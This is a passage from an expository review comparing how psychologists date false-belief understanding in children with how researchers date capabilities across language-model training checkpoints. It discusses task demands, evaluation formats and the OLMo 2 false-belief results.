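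If masking is right, false-belief scores should be linked to executive function, the set of skills that includes working memory and holding back a response. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, found a moderate link in 102 studies of nearly 10,000 children aged three to six. But this correlation would appear whether children need these skills to acquire the concept of belief or only to show it in a test. Masking would be less plausible if toddlers kept failing a version of the test after showing that they could meet all its other demands. Chinese preschoolers, who tend to have good inhibitory control, still do not beat chance on the standard task. Setoh and colleagues reply that inhibition is only one demand among several. That may be true, but no result could refute the account if researchers can add a new demand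 after every failure.

Perner and Wellman hold that younger children know that people see and want things but do not yet grasp that someone's picture of the world can be wrong. In a related account, Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that toddlers first learn to respond suitably to a mistaken person they are dealing with, and only at preschool age can they step back and judge what that person thinks. The claim that a fundamental change happens at about four would be hard to maintain if two-year-olds in several laboratories answered direct questions correctly in a version of the test that they could not pass just by pointing to the last place.

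Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. One works quickly from infancy but handles only simple cases, such as where someone last saw an object. The other is slower and more flexible, depends on language and executive function, and develops in the preschool years. On this account, infants can pass looking tests without the understanding that four-year-olds use to answer questions. The quick system should fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is. For example, a person who sees the red side of a toy and later its blue side may think there are two toys. In 2013, Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported that people's eye movements showed this limit. However, Scott and Baillargeon had reported in 2009 that 18-month-olds understand false beliefs about identity. If other laboratories confirmed that result, it would count against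 the proposed limits.

The most sceptical explanations involve no understanding of belief. Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that infants have learned rules about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. In *Do infants really understand false belief?* (2005), Ruffman and Perner also drew a parallel with puzzling results on infants' reasoning about solid objects. Cecilia Heyes argued in 2014 that infants may simply look longer at new sights. Her explanation would lose support if changing the number of familiarisation trials and the delay before the test made no difference to Onishi and Baillargeon's result.

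A behaviour rule is harder to refute because critics can usually find one that fits. One way to test such a rule is to give infants an experience that could teach them what another person can see, but not how that person will behave. Atsushi Senju and colleagues did this in 2011 with two kinds of blindfold that looked alike, one opaque and one easy to see through. Only 18-month-olds who had worn the opaque kind later looked to the place where a blindfolded person would falsely believe an object to be. This is good evidence against a simple rule, but it relies on anticipatory looking (looking to where someone is about to go), and researchers have had great trouble replicating results from that method.

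### The replication record

In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* (2017), Powell, Hobbs and colleagues repeated several infant studies that they wanted to build on. In one, a woman puts a toy tiger in a box and leaves. Someone else moves the tiger to a second box and locks both boxes. When the woman returns and tugs at the empty box, the child can help her. Most children of about 18 months (59 out of 94) went to the box with the tiger, as in the original study. However, Powell's group did not run the comparison in which the woman knows about the move. A child might also fetch the tiger after realising only that the woman doesn't know where it is, without working out where she thinks it is.

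Powell and her co-authors also replicated the finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to other people's ignorance. They could not reproduce the looking-time result in two large samples, the first more than two and a half times as large as the original studies' samples. When an actor had not seen the toy being moved, infants seemed to have no clear expectation about where she would reach. The procedure differed from Onishi and Baillargeon's in several ways, which may explain the failure. But they also suggest that 18-month-olds may track whether someone knows about a change without consistently representing what that person believes.

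In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues repeated four influential anticipatory-looking tasks using the original materials. Only one replicated reliably, and it stopped working when they removed confounds from the design. That year, Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy also collected 65 published and unpublished replication studies of looking tests and other implicit measures. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues report in the published plan for *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults* that failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes.

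Some failures on false-belief tests reveal little about whether children understand belief. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds look ahead to where a mistaken person will search. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, whose authors included two from the original study, tested 160 children of that age with the same videos. Only about half looked to the right place even in trials where they did not have to consider a belief. Because the videos often failed to get toddlers to anticipate a simple action, the test could not show whether they anticipate one based on a false belief.

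The failure in Kaltefleiter and colleagues' study was more informative. They followed 185 children, testing as many as they could at 27, 36 and 52 months. In one kind of trial, the character falsely believed that an object was in the last place it had been before it disappeared. In the other, she believed that it was in the first place it had been. At all three ages, children looked to the correct side more often than chance in the first kind of trial and less often than chance in the second. The children seem to have looked at the object's last place regardless of what the character believed, which is also the simpler explanation for Setoh's results.

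The largest study comes from ManyBabies 2, a consortium of laboratories that includes Baillargeon, Perner and several researchers who had reported failed replications. The consortium began by testing whether viewers distinguish between someone who knows where an object is and someone who doesn't, which most theories expect children to grasp before false belief. Schuwerk and colleagues (2025) tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full manuscript. In the study's animation, a mouse runs through a forked tunnel and hides in a box near one of the exits, then switches to the box near the other. A bear that wants to find the mouse either sees the switch or misses it. The bear then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds an eye tracker records which exit the viewer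 watches.

Adults did as predicted. According to the fitted statistical model, when they looked at the exits, they spent about 58% of that time on the exit nearest the mouse if the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% if the bear did not. Toddlers spent about 56% when the bear knew and 66% when it did not. The toddlers could anticipate the bear's actions, but the difference between the conditions was the opposite of the one predicted.

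The researchers offer several explanations. Toddlers looked back and forth between the mouse and the bear less than adults did, so they may not have noticed what the bear could see. Or they may have understood that the bear was lost and expected the mouse to give it a signal. The first explanation is a form of masking, even though the test was meant to have few demands. ManyBabies 2 has not yet tested false belief.

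### What an early date can mean

The rise in correct answers between ages three and five is among the best-established findings in this field. Three-year-olds sometimes look to the right place but give the wrong answer, and it is uncertain how much their looking reflects an understanding of the other person's belief rather than where the object last was. Children of 18 months to two years adjust their help to what another person has missed, but ManyBabies 2 did not find the same sensitivity in their eye movements. Infants of 15 months may represent the content of a false belief, but this claim is poorly supported.

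A test with fewer demands may measure a different ability. The worked example with c and d assumed that removing the answer format left the ability unchanged. But when psychologists replaced the question about Maxi with a measure of looking, they may have begun testing something simpler than an understanding of belief, such as the ability to tell whether a person has seen a change. In that case, 15 months could be a reasonable date for the simpler ability and four years for the understanding of belief, and task demands would not explain the gap between them.

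An early date that rests on one implicit measure also needs replication and agreement with other measures. Kaltefleiter and colleagues report that infants who do well on one kind of implicit test often do not do well on another. They also cite a meta-analysis in which most of the positive findings came from early studies with small samples. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) adds support from a different kind of measure. It reports that toddlers judge characters by what they meant to do, even when a false belief about a toy's location prevents the intended outcome.

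Researchers can also check whether infants who pass an implicit test later do better on the standard task than those who fail. One project found such a link between 18 months and four years, and found it again when the children were five and nearly six. Another research group that followed children from infancy found no link.

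## Easier and harder tests of the same ability in language models

A checkpoint doesn't change between tests, whereas a child taking a second test is a little older, more tired and more practised. So if a checkpoint reliably passes one test of an ability and fails another, the difference must come from the tests. Since 2023, several research groups have used this advantage to find out how much task demands affect language models, and whether they affect weak models more than strong ones.

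### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A model may fail a question about grammar and still assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, as the checkpoint tested on "Every child has studied" did. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared asking models questions with measuring the probabilities they assign to text. They point out that a model that handled questions about the next word perfectly would give each word the same probability after the question as after the text alone.

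Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, both by reading their probabilities directly and by asking them questions. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, pick the more plausible ending (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and pick the more grammatical of two. Each question came in three wordings. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The smallest Flan-T5 model was one of the few exceptions, as it predicted last words better when the prompt included an instruction to do so. In general, the less a task and its wording resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the direct probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have learned a rule of grammar even if it fails questions about it.

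The linguist Roni Katzir argued that language models leave no room for a distinction between competence and performance. In his view, a person who misreads a complicated sentence can recover with more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long one waits, so its errors reflect gaps in its competence. Hu and Levy answer that one can treat the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its replies to questions as its performance. They add that models may correct their errors when the prompt contains worked examples, or when they can use extra time to write out their reasoning before answering.

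Outsiders often cannot run the easier test, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to text. OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary text from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Researchers may only be able to test a closed model by asking it questions.

### The demand gap

Hu and Frank tested whether these differences are larger for weaker models, as they seem to be for younger children. A weak model might instead fail every version of a test, which would leave no difference. The experiments used two contrasts, each covering two abilities. In the first, the model either writes an answer or chooses from a list, in which case the researcher compares the probabilities of the listed answers. In the second, the researcher either asks the model about a piece of text or directly measures the probability the model assigns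 to that text.

| Ability | Example | Harder test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete a grid of digits | Write the missing digits | Make the right digits more probable than the other options |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | Write the answer | Make $1.50 more probable than the tempting $3 |
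| Word prediction | A passage about breakfast outdoors that ends with the lack of "coffee" | Make "coffee" probable after a question about the next word | Make "coffee" probable straight after the passage |
| Grammaticality | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | Make the right reply, 1 or 2, more probable | Make the right sentence more probable |

In the digit example, the first row is 5 9 3, 8 9 2, 1 9 7; the second is 8 4 7, 1 4 3, 5 4 2; and the third begins 1 2 2, 5 2 7. The middle digit stays the same within a row. Each row's first digits are 1, 5 and 8 in some order, and its last digits are 2, 3 and 7 in some order, so the missing group is 8 2 3.

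Hu and Frank argue that a language model may pick the right answer from a list before it can write that answer, because the answer can be more probable than the others on the list and still be too improbable for the model to write. Infants show a similar gap. At six to nine months, they look at objects that adults name, before they can say the names. This is a weak reason to expect the same of models, since part of what holds infants back is the difficulty of producing speech.

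They define the demand gap as the score on the easier test minus the score on the harder one. For every ability except word prediction, where the score is already a log probability, they measure it in log odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Suppose a small model gets 30% on the easier test and 5% on the harder one, and a large model gets 80% and 50%:

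Small model: ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.05/0.95) = −0.85 + 2.94 = 2.10

Large model: ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 1.39 − 0 = 1.39

The gap between the small and large models shrinks from 2.10 to 1.39 in log odds but grows from 25 to 30 in percentage points. It shrinks in log odds because the easier test multiplies the small model's odds of success by about eight and the large model's by four. Log odds are a sensible scale, but the claim that the gap shrinks depends on using them.

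Hu and Frank tested 13 base models from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral), with 1 to 70 billion weights. The gap between the easier and harder tests tended to shrink as models got larger in all four domains. To check whether chance could explain this, they tested for an interaction, meaning that extra size changes the score on one test more than on the other. The interaction was significant for analogical reasoning (z = 2.63, p = 0.009), word prediction (t = 7.65, p = 0.005) and, only just under the usual threshold of 0.05, grammaticality (z = 2.00, p = 0.046). It was not significant for reflective reasoning.

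The reflective problems show why a large gap need not mean that a model has a hidden ability. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred odd answers to both. A small model can therefore do well when choosing between the two because it lacks the larger models' preference for the tempting answer, $3, even if it can't work out the price of the coat.

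Guessing causes a related problem. A model that knows nothing will get about half of two-choice questions right, but almost none if it has to write the answers. If it scores 50% and 1%, its demand gap is 4.6, larger than either gap in the example above. The gap between choosing and writing could therefore shrink partly because small models are only guessing. The grammaticality result does not have this weakness, because guessing gives 50% on both tests. The word prediction result does not have it either, but its easier test is exactly what pretraining teaches a model to do.

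### The gap during training

Hu and Frank also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten checkpoints. They tested only analogical reasoning and word prediction, because even the finished model did badly on the harder tests of the other two abilities. Early in training, the model improved faster at choosing digits than at writing them. Guessing would have left its score for choosing flat, so the improvement is better evidence of an ability that did not yet appear in its written answers. In word prediction, the probability of the right word rose quickly and levelled off when measured directly, but climbed more steadily when measured after a question. The interaction between training step and test was significant for both abilities (z = 2.64 for analogies and t = 24.4 for words).

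These curves support the claim that easier tests detect abilities earlier, but they do not show how much earlier. Hu and Frank compare slopes without setting a pass mark, and ten checkpoints from one run would give only a rough date. For grammaticality, the harder test may miss the ability entirely rather than detect it late. The finished OLMo 7B did little better than chance when asked to reply with 1 or 2, so a researcher who used only that question would find no onset.

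The gap did not shrink in every family. It stayed fairly flat across sizes in the Pythia models for both kinds of reasoning and for grammaticality, and in OLMo for grammaticality. Hu and Frank speculate that Pythia differs because its models had seen only about 207 billion tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the other models whose totals are known. They used only one wording for each question about a text, though Hu and Levy's earlier results with three wordings were similar. Some of the test items may have been in the models' training data, but there is no obvious reason why that would help with one test more than the other. All of the models date from early 2024 or before and are small by current standards, so the results are better evidence about early checkpoints and small models than about today's largest ones.

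### Letters and completions

People who build models have the same problem when they check whether a training run is going well. *OLMES* includes a school science question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of. The model has to either predict the letter "B" or, in the completion format, make "iron" the most probable answer without seeing the options. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of such questions, the weakest eight of 15 base models scored near chance with letters but above chance with completions.

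*OLMES* also plots scores in both formats over the training of one model, OLMo-7B-0424, on the exam-style benchmark MMLU. Completion scores gave a useful signal early, while scores for answering with a letter stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens. If a researcher dated exam knowledge from the first score above chance, the same checkpoints would give dates up to 400 billion tokens apart, depending on the format.

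In other models, the lettered score takes longer to rise. It took about a trillion tokens in OLMoE. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes the training of a small multilingual model, reports that the developers of another small model, SmolLM2, saw its score rise above chance only after six trillion. These models differ in size and training data, and each figure comes from a single run. Still, SmolLM2 very likely learned something useful for an exam from its first six trillion tokens. Gamayun's developers were limited to 2.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, so they did not wait for the model to pick up the format. They had another model write multiple-choice questions about web documents and used these in post-training. They also compared other small models before and after post-training. Post-training made little or no difference to the lettered scores of models pretrained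 on more than ten trillion tokens, presumably because pretraining had already taught them the format.

Recent studies of small models also find that completions are better for following early training. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) reports this for a model with 1.6 billion parameters on an Arabic version of MMLU. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, written by the organisers of a competition to design tests for early checkpoints, reports that completions gave informative learning curves on MMLU when the usual multiple-choice format did not.

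Later in training, the order reverses. OLMo-7B-0424 went on to do much better with letters, while its completion scores levelled off. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with completions. The difference persists in newer work. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports one set of MMLU scores that range from 79% to 81% with answer symbols and from 48% to 59% with completions.

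The completion format has its own demands. The model cannot compare the options side by side, and an option such as "none of the above" makes little sense without the others. A correct answer can also lose because its wording is unusual. For example, "whirlpool bath" is a less common phrase than "bathtub". Longer answers are usually less probable too, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. Testers try to correct for length, for example by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters in the answer.

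Which format gives the earlier date depends on the pass mark, because the curves cross. If any score above chance counts as a pass, completions give the earlier date for OLMo-7B-0424. If the pass mark is 50%, letters would probably give the earlier date, since the finished model scores 54% on MMLU with letters and completions may never reach 50%.

### Misunderstanding the instructions

A model may also fail because it does a different task from the one the researcher intended. In an n-back test, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. The person must keep the last n letters in mind and update them with each new one. When Gong and colleagues gave the test to GPT-3.5 in 2024, its scores fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back. They concluded that its working memory could hold about three items, apparently much like a person's.

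Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, questioned this. They had eight models name the letter each was comparing with the current one, so that a wrong answer would show which letter the model had used. All eight were perfect at 1-back. At 2-back, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time, and the worst, Qwen 1.5 14B, only 9% of the time. From the beginning of a sequence to the end, Qwen almost always named the letter one place back instead. An experimenter who saw a person do this would conclude that the person had misunderstood the instructions.

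Hu and Lewis then gave each model 2-back instructions and measured the probability it assigned to three sets of answers, one correct for 1-back, one for 2-back and one for 3-back. Qwen gave the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even after a full demonstration of 2-back. Gemma 2 27B, a mid-performing model, gave the highest probability to the 2-back answers only after a demonstration, while Llama did so from the instructions alone. The researchers also had the models practise on four-letter sequences and corrected them after each attempt. In ten attempts, Qwen never got two sequences in a row right. Four letters put little strain on memory, so this is good evidence that Qwen had not understood the task.

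Gemma's result is harder to interpret. It started with 2-back but drifted to 1-back about halfway through the sequence. Its own mistakes seem to have contributed, because when Hu and Lewis filled the earlier part of the sequence with 1-back answers, Gemma became more likely to keep giving them. Hu and Lewis treat this as a failure to keep to the task, separate from any limit on memory for letters. But holding on to an instruction could also count as part of working memory, in which case Gemma's low score partly reflects a working memory limit.

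In another version, the models had to recite the last few letters before each answer. Even the weakest models improved greatly, so they could retrieve the letters. Hu and Lewis include this result only for comparison, because people taking the test have no time to recite, and reciting makes it a different task. Testing successive checkpoints this way might give an earlier date, but it would not be a date for what psychologists measure with n-back.

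### When choosing is harder than producing

Hu and Frank treat choosing an answer as less demanding than writing one, but whether it is depends on the other options. West, Lu, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people 13 language tasks, including dialogue, summarising and common sense. Each task had a version that required writing an answer and one that required choosing an answer. On ten of the tasks, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing.

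This compares models with people, so it does not by itself show that a model chose worse than it wrote. The results for summaries are more direct evidence. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a news article when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when the wrong ones had subtle faults. People remained accurate in the second case. Oh and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, also found that models were worse at evaluating answers than at producing them, though the models sometimes graded answers correctly on subjects in which they lacked competence.

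Scoring probably explains part of this. Raters in West and colleagues' study could accept any good summary a model wrote, but only one option counted as correct when the model had to choose. The digit problems have one right answer in both versions, so writing the answer has no such advantage. Hu and Frank suggest that hard distractors explain the difference between the two studies, and add that a researcher who wants to expose a model's weaknesses will design a harder test than one who wants to discover what it can do. Rewriting the wrong answers could therefore change the date for "recognising a good summary" a lot.

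### Removing demands without removing the ability

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are too quick to treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, a bias they call auxiliary oversight. In their view, psychologists who study people use the distinction between competence and performance to question both successes and failures, but researchers who study models use it almost only to question successes. They suspect that these researchers reasonably want to avoid mistaking models for people, but warn that adding an opposite bias does not correct the first.

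Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. However, the study gave people instructions, training and feedback without giving the models any of these. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the tester allows. It had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", but after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". This is a counterexample to Katzir's claim that more time doesn't help a model.

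A researcher who keeps simplifying a test until the model passes may end up with a test that anything could pass. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that tests of human-like abilities rely too much on simplified tasks that do not reflect real situations. They are concerned with how far models resemble people, but the problem also affects dating, because a checkpoint that passes only a simplified test may be unable to do anything a user would recognise as the ability. They also found that 117 people answering questions from nine benchmarks agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average, so a model's low score may partly reflect reasonable answers marked as errors.

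Neither side can settle a particular case by general argument, but some controls help. One is to keep the answer format and make the content trivial. In Hu and Lewis's study, the 1-back test served this purpose. Every model was perfect at it, so trouble with the answer format could not explain the failures at 2-back. For lettered questions, a researcher could state in the question that the Earth's core is mostly iron and then ask which option says so. If a checkpoint fails that question, its score on lettered questions is not evidence of whether it knows any geology.

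A simplified test also needs a control that should fail it. In Baillargeon's experiment, the control was infants who saw no box, and they should not have looked longer at the full swing. For a language model, the control can be an untrained checkpoint or a model given the possible answers without the question. If the model still assigns more probability to "iron" without the question, the test is partly measuring how common the word is. One of the corrections in *OLMES* adjusts for this by dividing the probability of each answer by its probability after the bare word "Answer:".

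Another way to check a simplified test is to make its content harder while keeping the format the same. If the test still measures the ability, scores should fall. When Hu and Lewis gave Llama longer versions of the n-back test, the share of letters it named correctly fell gradually, to 57% at 10-back. Up to 9-back, the model still assigned higher probability to the answers for the correct task than to those for any other task. We would expect this from a model that understands the task and is approaching a real limit.

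Researchers can also keep the test unchanged and teach the checkpoint its format. *Fine-Tune on the Format* (Bunn et al., 2025) does this by briefly training the checkpoint on other multiple-choice questions before testing it.

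## False-belief tests run on successive training checkpoints

The false-belief task is about as easy as it can be for a language model when the model reads a short story and only has to give the right hiding place a higher probability than the wrong one. In 2026, two research groups gave this test to checkpoints of the same open models, and both found that the scores depend heavily on a single verb. Even an easy test like this one can therefore give a misleading date for when a capability emerges.

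### The passages

Both groups used 192 passages that Sean Trott and others published in 2023. The passages come from 12 scenarios in which one character puts something away and another moves it. In one, David and Marta bring wine home for a party. David puts it in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. The story can then continue in two ways and end in two ways:

| David's belief | What happens next | Explicit ending | Implicit ending | Right answer |
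|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | David goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is away. He returns and wants to serve it. | David thinks the wine is in the… | David goes to get the wine from the… | Garage |
| True | David sees Marta move the wine to the fridge. He goes out for snacks, returns and wants to serve it. | David thinks the wine is in the… | David goes to get the wine from the… | Fridge |

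Each of these four combinations has four versions, which mention the two places in different orders. The 12 scenarios therefore give 48 passages per combination. A model that always repeated the place mentioned last would score 50%. People who completed the passages answered correctly about 83% of the time.

The true-belief passages are the control for a model that picks the wine's old place regardless of what David saw. Such a model will get every false-belief passage right and every true-belief passage wrong.

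### Scores during training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested checkpoints from two model families. The four Pythia models had up to 12 billion weights and were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The three OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 and 13 billion weights and were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens. Overall accuracy stayed at chance in every Pythia model and in the smallest OLMo 2 model. The 7B and 13B models improved, but only towards the end of pretraining. The researchers concluded that a model must be both large and trained on a lot of text to do better than chance.

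Accuracy differed greatly between the two endings, which the overall figure doesn't show. Averaged over its pretraining checkpoints, OLMo 2 13B got 68% of the false-belief passages right with "thinks" and only 30% without it. On true-belief passages, it got 50% with "thinks" and 78% without. Late in pretraining, its accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" dropped suddenly below chance, while its accuracy on false-belief passages without "thinks" rose to slightly above chance. The change may have been less sudden than it looks, because the checkpoints are spaced logarithmically, with wide gaps between the late ones.

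Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 evenly spaced pretraining checkpoints from each of four OLMo 2 models, including one with 32 billion weights. They also found that scores on true and false beliefs diverged during training. By their measure, OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar benchmark after 0.05% of its training tokens but beat chance on false beliefs only after 12.5%. Its grammar score then held steady, while its false-belief score fluctuated and later got worse. When they tested every available checkpoint of the 7B model, scores varied considerably between checkpoints, so a date based on the first checkpoint above chance would depend partly on luck.

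### Separating sensitivity from a response tendency

Suppose a model ignores what David saw and picks the old place with probability s. Its accuracy is then s on false-belief passages and 1 − s on true-belief ones. If training raises s from 0.3 to 0.9, false-belief accuracy rises from 30% to 90%, while true-belief accuracy falls from 70% to 10%. The average of the two stays at 50%, but the rise in false-belief accuracy could be mistaken for a new ability.

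A better measure is how much more often the model picks the old place when David missed the move than when he saw it:

sensitivity = false-belief accuracy + true-belief accuracy − 1

This is 0 for a model that ignores David and 1 for a model that is always right. Applied to the accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report for the last pretraining checkpoints, it gives:

| Model | Ending | False belief | True belief | Sensitivity |
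|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | "thinks" | 29% | 75% | 0.04 |
| 1B | "goes to get" | 25% | 77% | 0.02 |
| 7B | "thinks" | 56% | 69% | 0.25 |
| 7B | "goes to get" | 4% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 13B | "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 0.13 |
| 13B | "goes to get" | 54% | 90% | 0.44 |
| 32B | "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 0.33 |
| 32B | "goes to get" | 83% | 75% | 0.58 |

The 13B model's 94% on false beliefs with "thinks" is weak evidence that it tracks what the character knows. With that ending, the model picks the old place 94% of the time when the character missed the move and 81% of the time when he saw it. With "goes to get", it picks the old place 54% of the time when he missed the move and 10% when he saw it, so its 54% on false beliefs doesn't mean it is guessing. The verb affects this model's choice more than the character's knowledge does. In true-belief passages, changing "goes to get" to "thinks" raises its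 choice of the old place from 10% to 81%.

Late in training, the 13B model's score rose on false-belief passages and fell on true-belief passages. Both changes were shifts towards the object's original location, so a stronger bias towards that location could explain both. If the model had come to understand beliefs better, its false-belief score should have risen without a fall in its true-belief score.

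Besides shifting its tendency, the 13B model became more responsive to what the character had seen, but only the passages without "thinks" show this. In those passages, its sensitivity was 0.08 on average over pretraining and 0.44 at the end, and accuracy rose on both true and false beliefs. With "thinks", sensitivity was 0.18 on average and 0.13 at the end, so the rising false-belief score did not reflect a better grasp of what David knew. The averages and final scores come from different groups, which scored words slightly differently, but the increase without "thinks" is large.

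### Why the verb matters

A speaker who agrees with David about where the wine is would normally say that David "knows" where it is. Saying "thinks" instead hints that David may be wrong. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, compared 41 open models with 613 people who had each completed one passage. The verb "thinks" made people more likely to name the old place, and the size of this effect was near the middle of the models' range. But the character's knowledge affected people far more than it affected any model, and only 14 of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to it. The best models got 74.5% of the passages right. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in text could in principle account for people's response to the verb, but do not currently account for the full effect of the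 character's knowledge. A model that reacts to "thinks" may therefore have learned something real about English, which would be worth dating as a separate capability.

In the 17 models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, training to follow instructions weakened the effect of the word "thinks", and training to reason at length strengthened it. Larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones, so a test with only false-belief stories would overstate the benefit of size.

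Kouwenhoven's group also tried to produce the verb's effect by changing a model's internal activity. They ran the post-trained OLMo 2 7B on matching passages with and without "thinks" and averaged the difference in activity. For each scenario, they calculated this difference from the other 11, so it could not contain details of the story under test. They then added it while the model processed a passage that ended with "goes to get". Accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, and subtracting the difference had the opposite effect.

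This is good evidence that the model's internal representations of the two endings differ in a way that can change its answer. It does not isolate the meaning of "think", because one ending describes a belief and the other describes a trip to fetch something. The researchers say that the experiment needs more verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". They searched the OLMo training data and did not find the test passages, but similar stories are common in text about psychology, and they suspect that the largest model learned the general plot.

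### Three dates for one model

Here, a model passes one of the four kinds of passage if it answers at least 31 of the 48 passages of that kind correctly. A model that guessed would pass about 3% of the time if the passages were independent, and somewhat more often in practice because they come from only 12 scenarios.

At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B gets 45 of the false-belief passages with "thinks" right, so a researcher who used only these would find an onset during pretraining. It gets just 26 of the false-belief passages without "thinks" right, so a researcher who used only those would find no onset by that point. Rivière and colleagues report a marked improvement on them in post-training, so the onset would probably fall then. A researcher who required a pass on all four kinds of passage would find no onset at all, because the model gets only 9 of the true-belief passages with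 "thinks" right and post-training barely changes its results with that verb. Probably no earlier checkpoint passed all four either, since the model was below chance on one kind of passage before the late shift and below chance on another after it.

The first researcher would look for the source of the ability in the pretraining text and the second in the post-training data. The improvement in post-training looks more like a real gain than the high score with "thinks" does. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training had little effect on true-belief scores at most sizes, so the 13B model seems to have improved on false-belief passages without getting worse on true-belief ones.

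By the end of pretraining, the 32B model passes both kinds of false-belief passage but gets only 17 of the 48 true-belief passages with "thinks" right. An earlier checkpoint could still have passed all four kinds of passage. The 7B model fails both kinds of false-belief passage, getting 27 right of one and 2 of the other. Its overall accuracy is 57%, which a reader could easily mistake for an early ability to reason about beliefs.

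Requiring a model to pass all four kinds of passage is the safest way to rule out a response tendency, but it may be too strict. If the verb misleads people too, a model could understand beliefs and still fail an oddly worded true-belief passage.

The same doubt arises about the four- and five-year-olds who pass false-belief tasks but fail true-belief ones, which children pass only from about eight to ten. They may be using the crude rule that someone who has been away will pick the wrong place, or they may suspect a trick when an adult asks something so obvious. In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the most informative condition, one character had a true belief and another a false one, so there was a clear reason to ask about the true belief. Children using the crude rule should have answered wrongly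 about the character with the true belief, but the children did well on both questions.

William Fabricius, who proposed the rule, replied that only the oldest children had done well. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answered that he had included children who could not yet pass a false-belief test. Among those who could, every age group got at least 75% of the true-belief questions right. They acknowledge that this analysis was exploratory, but it shows why a drop on true-belief items does not by itself prove that an ability is missing.

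In a control somewhat like the story with two characters, Rivière and colleagues replaced David with Marta in the last sentence. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows it is in the fridge. After "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B still made the garage more probable. The odd wording might explain that. But the model also leaned towards the garage when David had missed the move, although the sentence was about Marta. The verb cannot explain this, and it suggests the model mixed up the two characters' beliefs.

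### Facts about the scene

To work out where David thinks the wine is, a reader has to keep track of what happened to it. Researchers can therefore check whether a model can track these events before it passes the belief test. A checkpoint that passed without this ability would probably be using a shortcut.

Rivière and colleagues had OLMo 2 13B complete sentences about where the object was at the start and end of the story, who first put it away, and who moved it. The model improved on the sentences about places earlier than on the belief test, and generally scored higher on them. It improved at grammar even earlier. We would expect knowledge of places to come before success on the belief test if knowledge of the scene supports reasoning about beliefs, but this order is weak evidence, because easier skills usually come first whether or not harder ones depend on them.

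On the questions about people, the model correctly named who moved the object but not who had first put it in place. Throughout pretraining, it tended to name the mover, whichever question it was asked. Its correct answers about the mover may therefore reflect only this bias, just as its correct answers about false beliefs may reflect a bias toward the object's old location. The bias toward the mover remained when the researchers used "put" in both questions to check whether the change of verb had caused it.

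The questions about places are better evidence, because their right answers differ and a fixed preference for one answer could not get both right. So the 13B model seems to have usable information about where the object was but poor information about who handled it. This makes its success on false beliefs harder to interpret, because the main reason to think that David expects to find the wine in the garage is that he put it there.

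### General machinery

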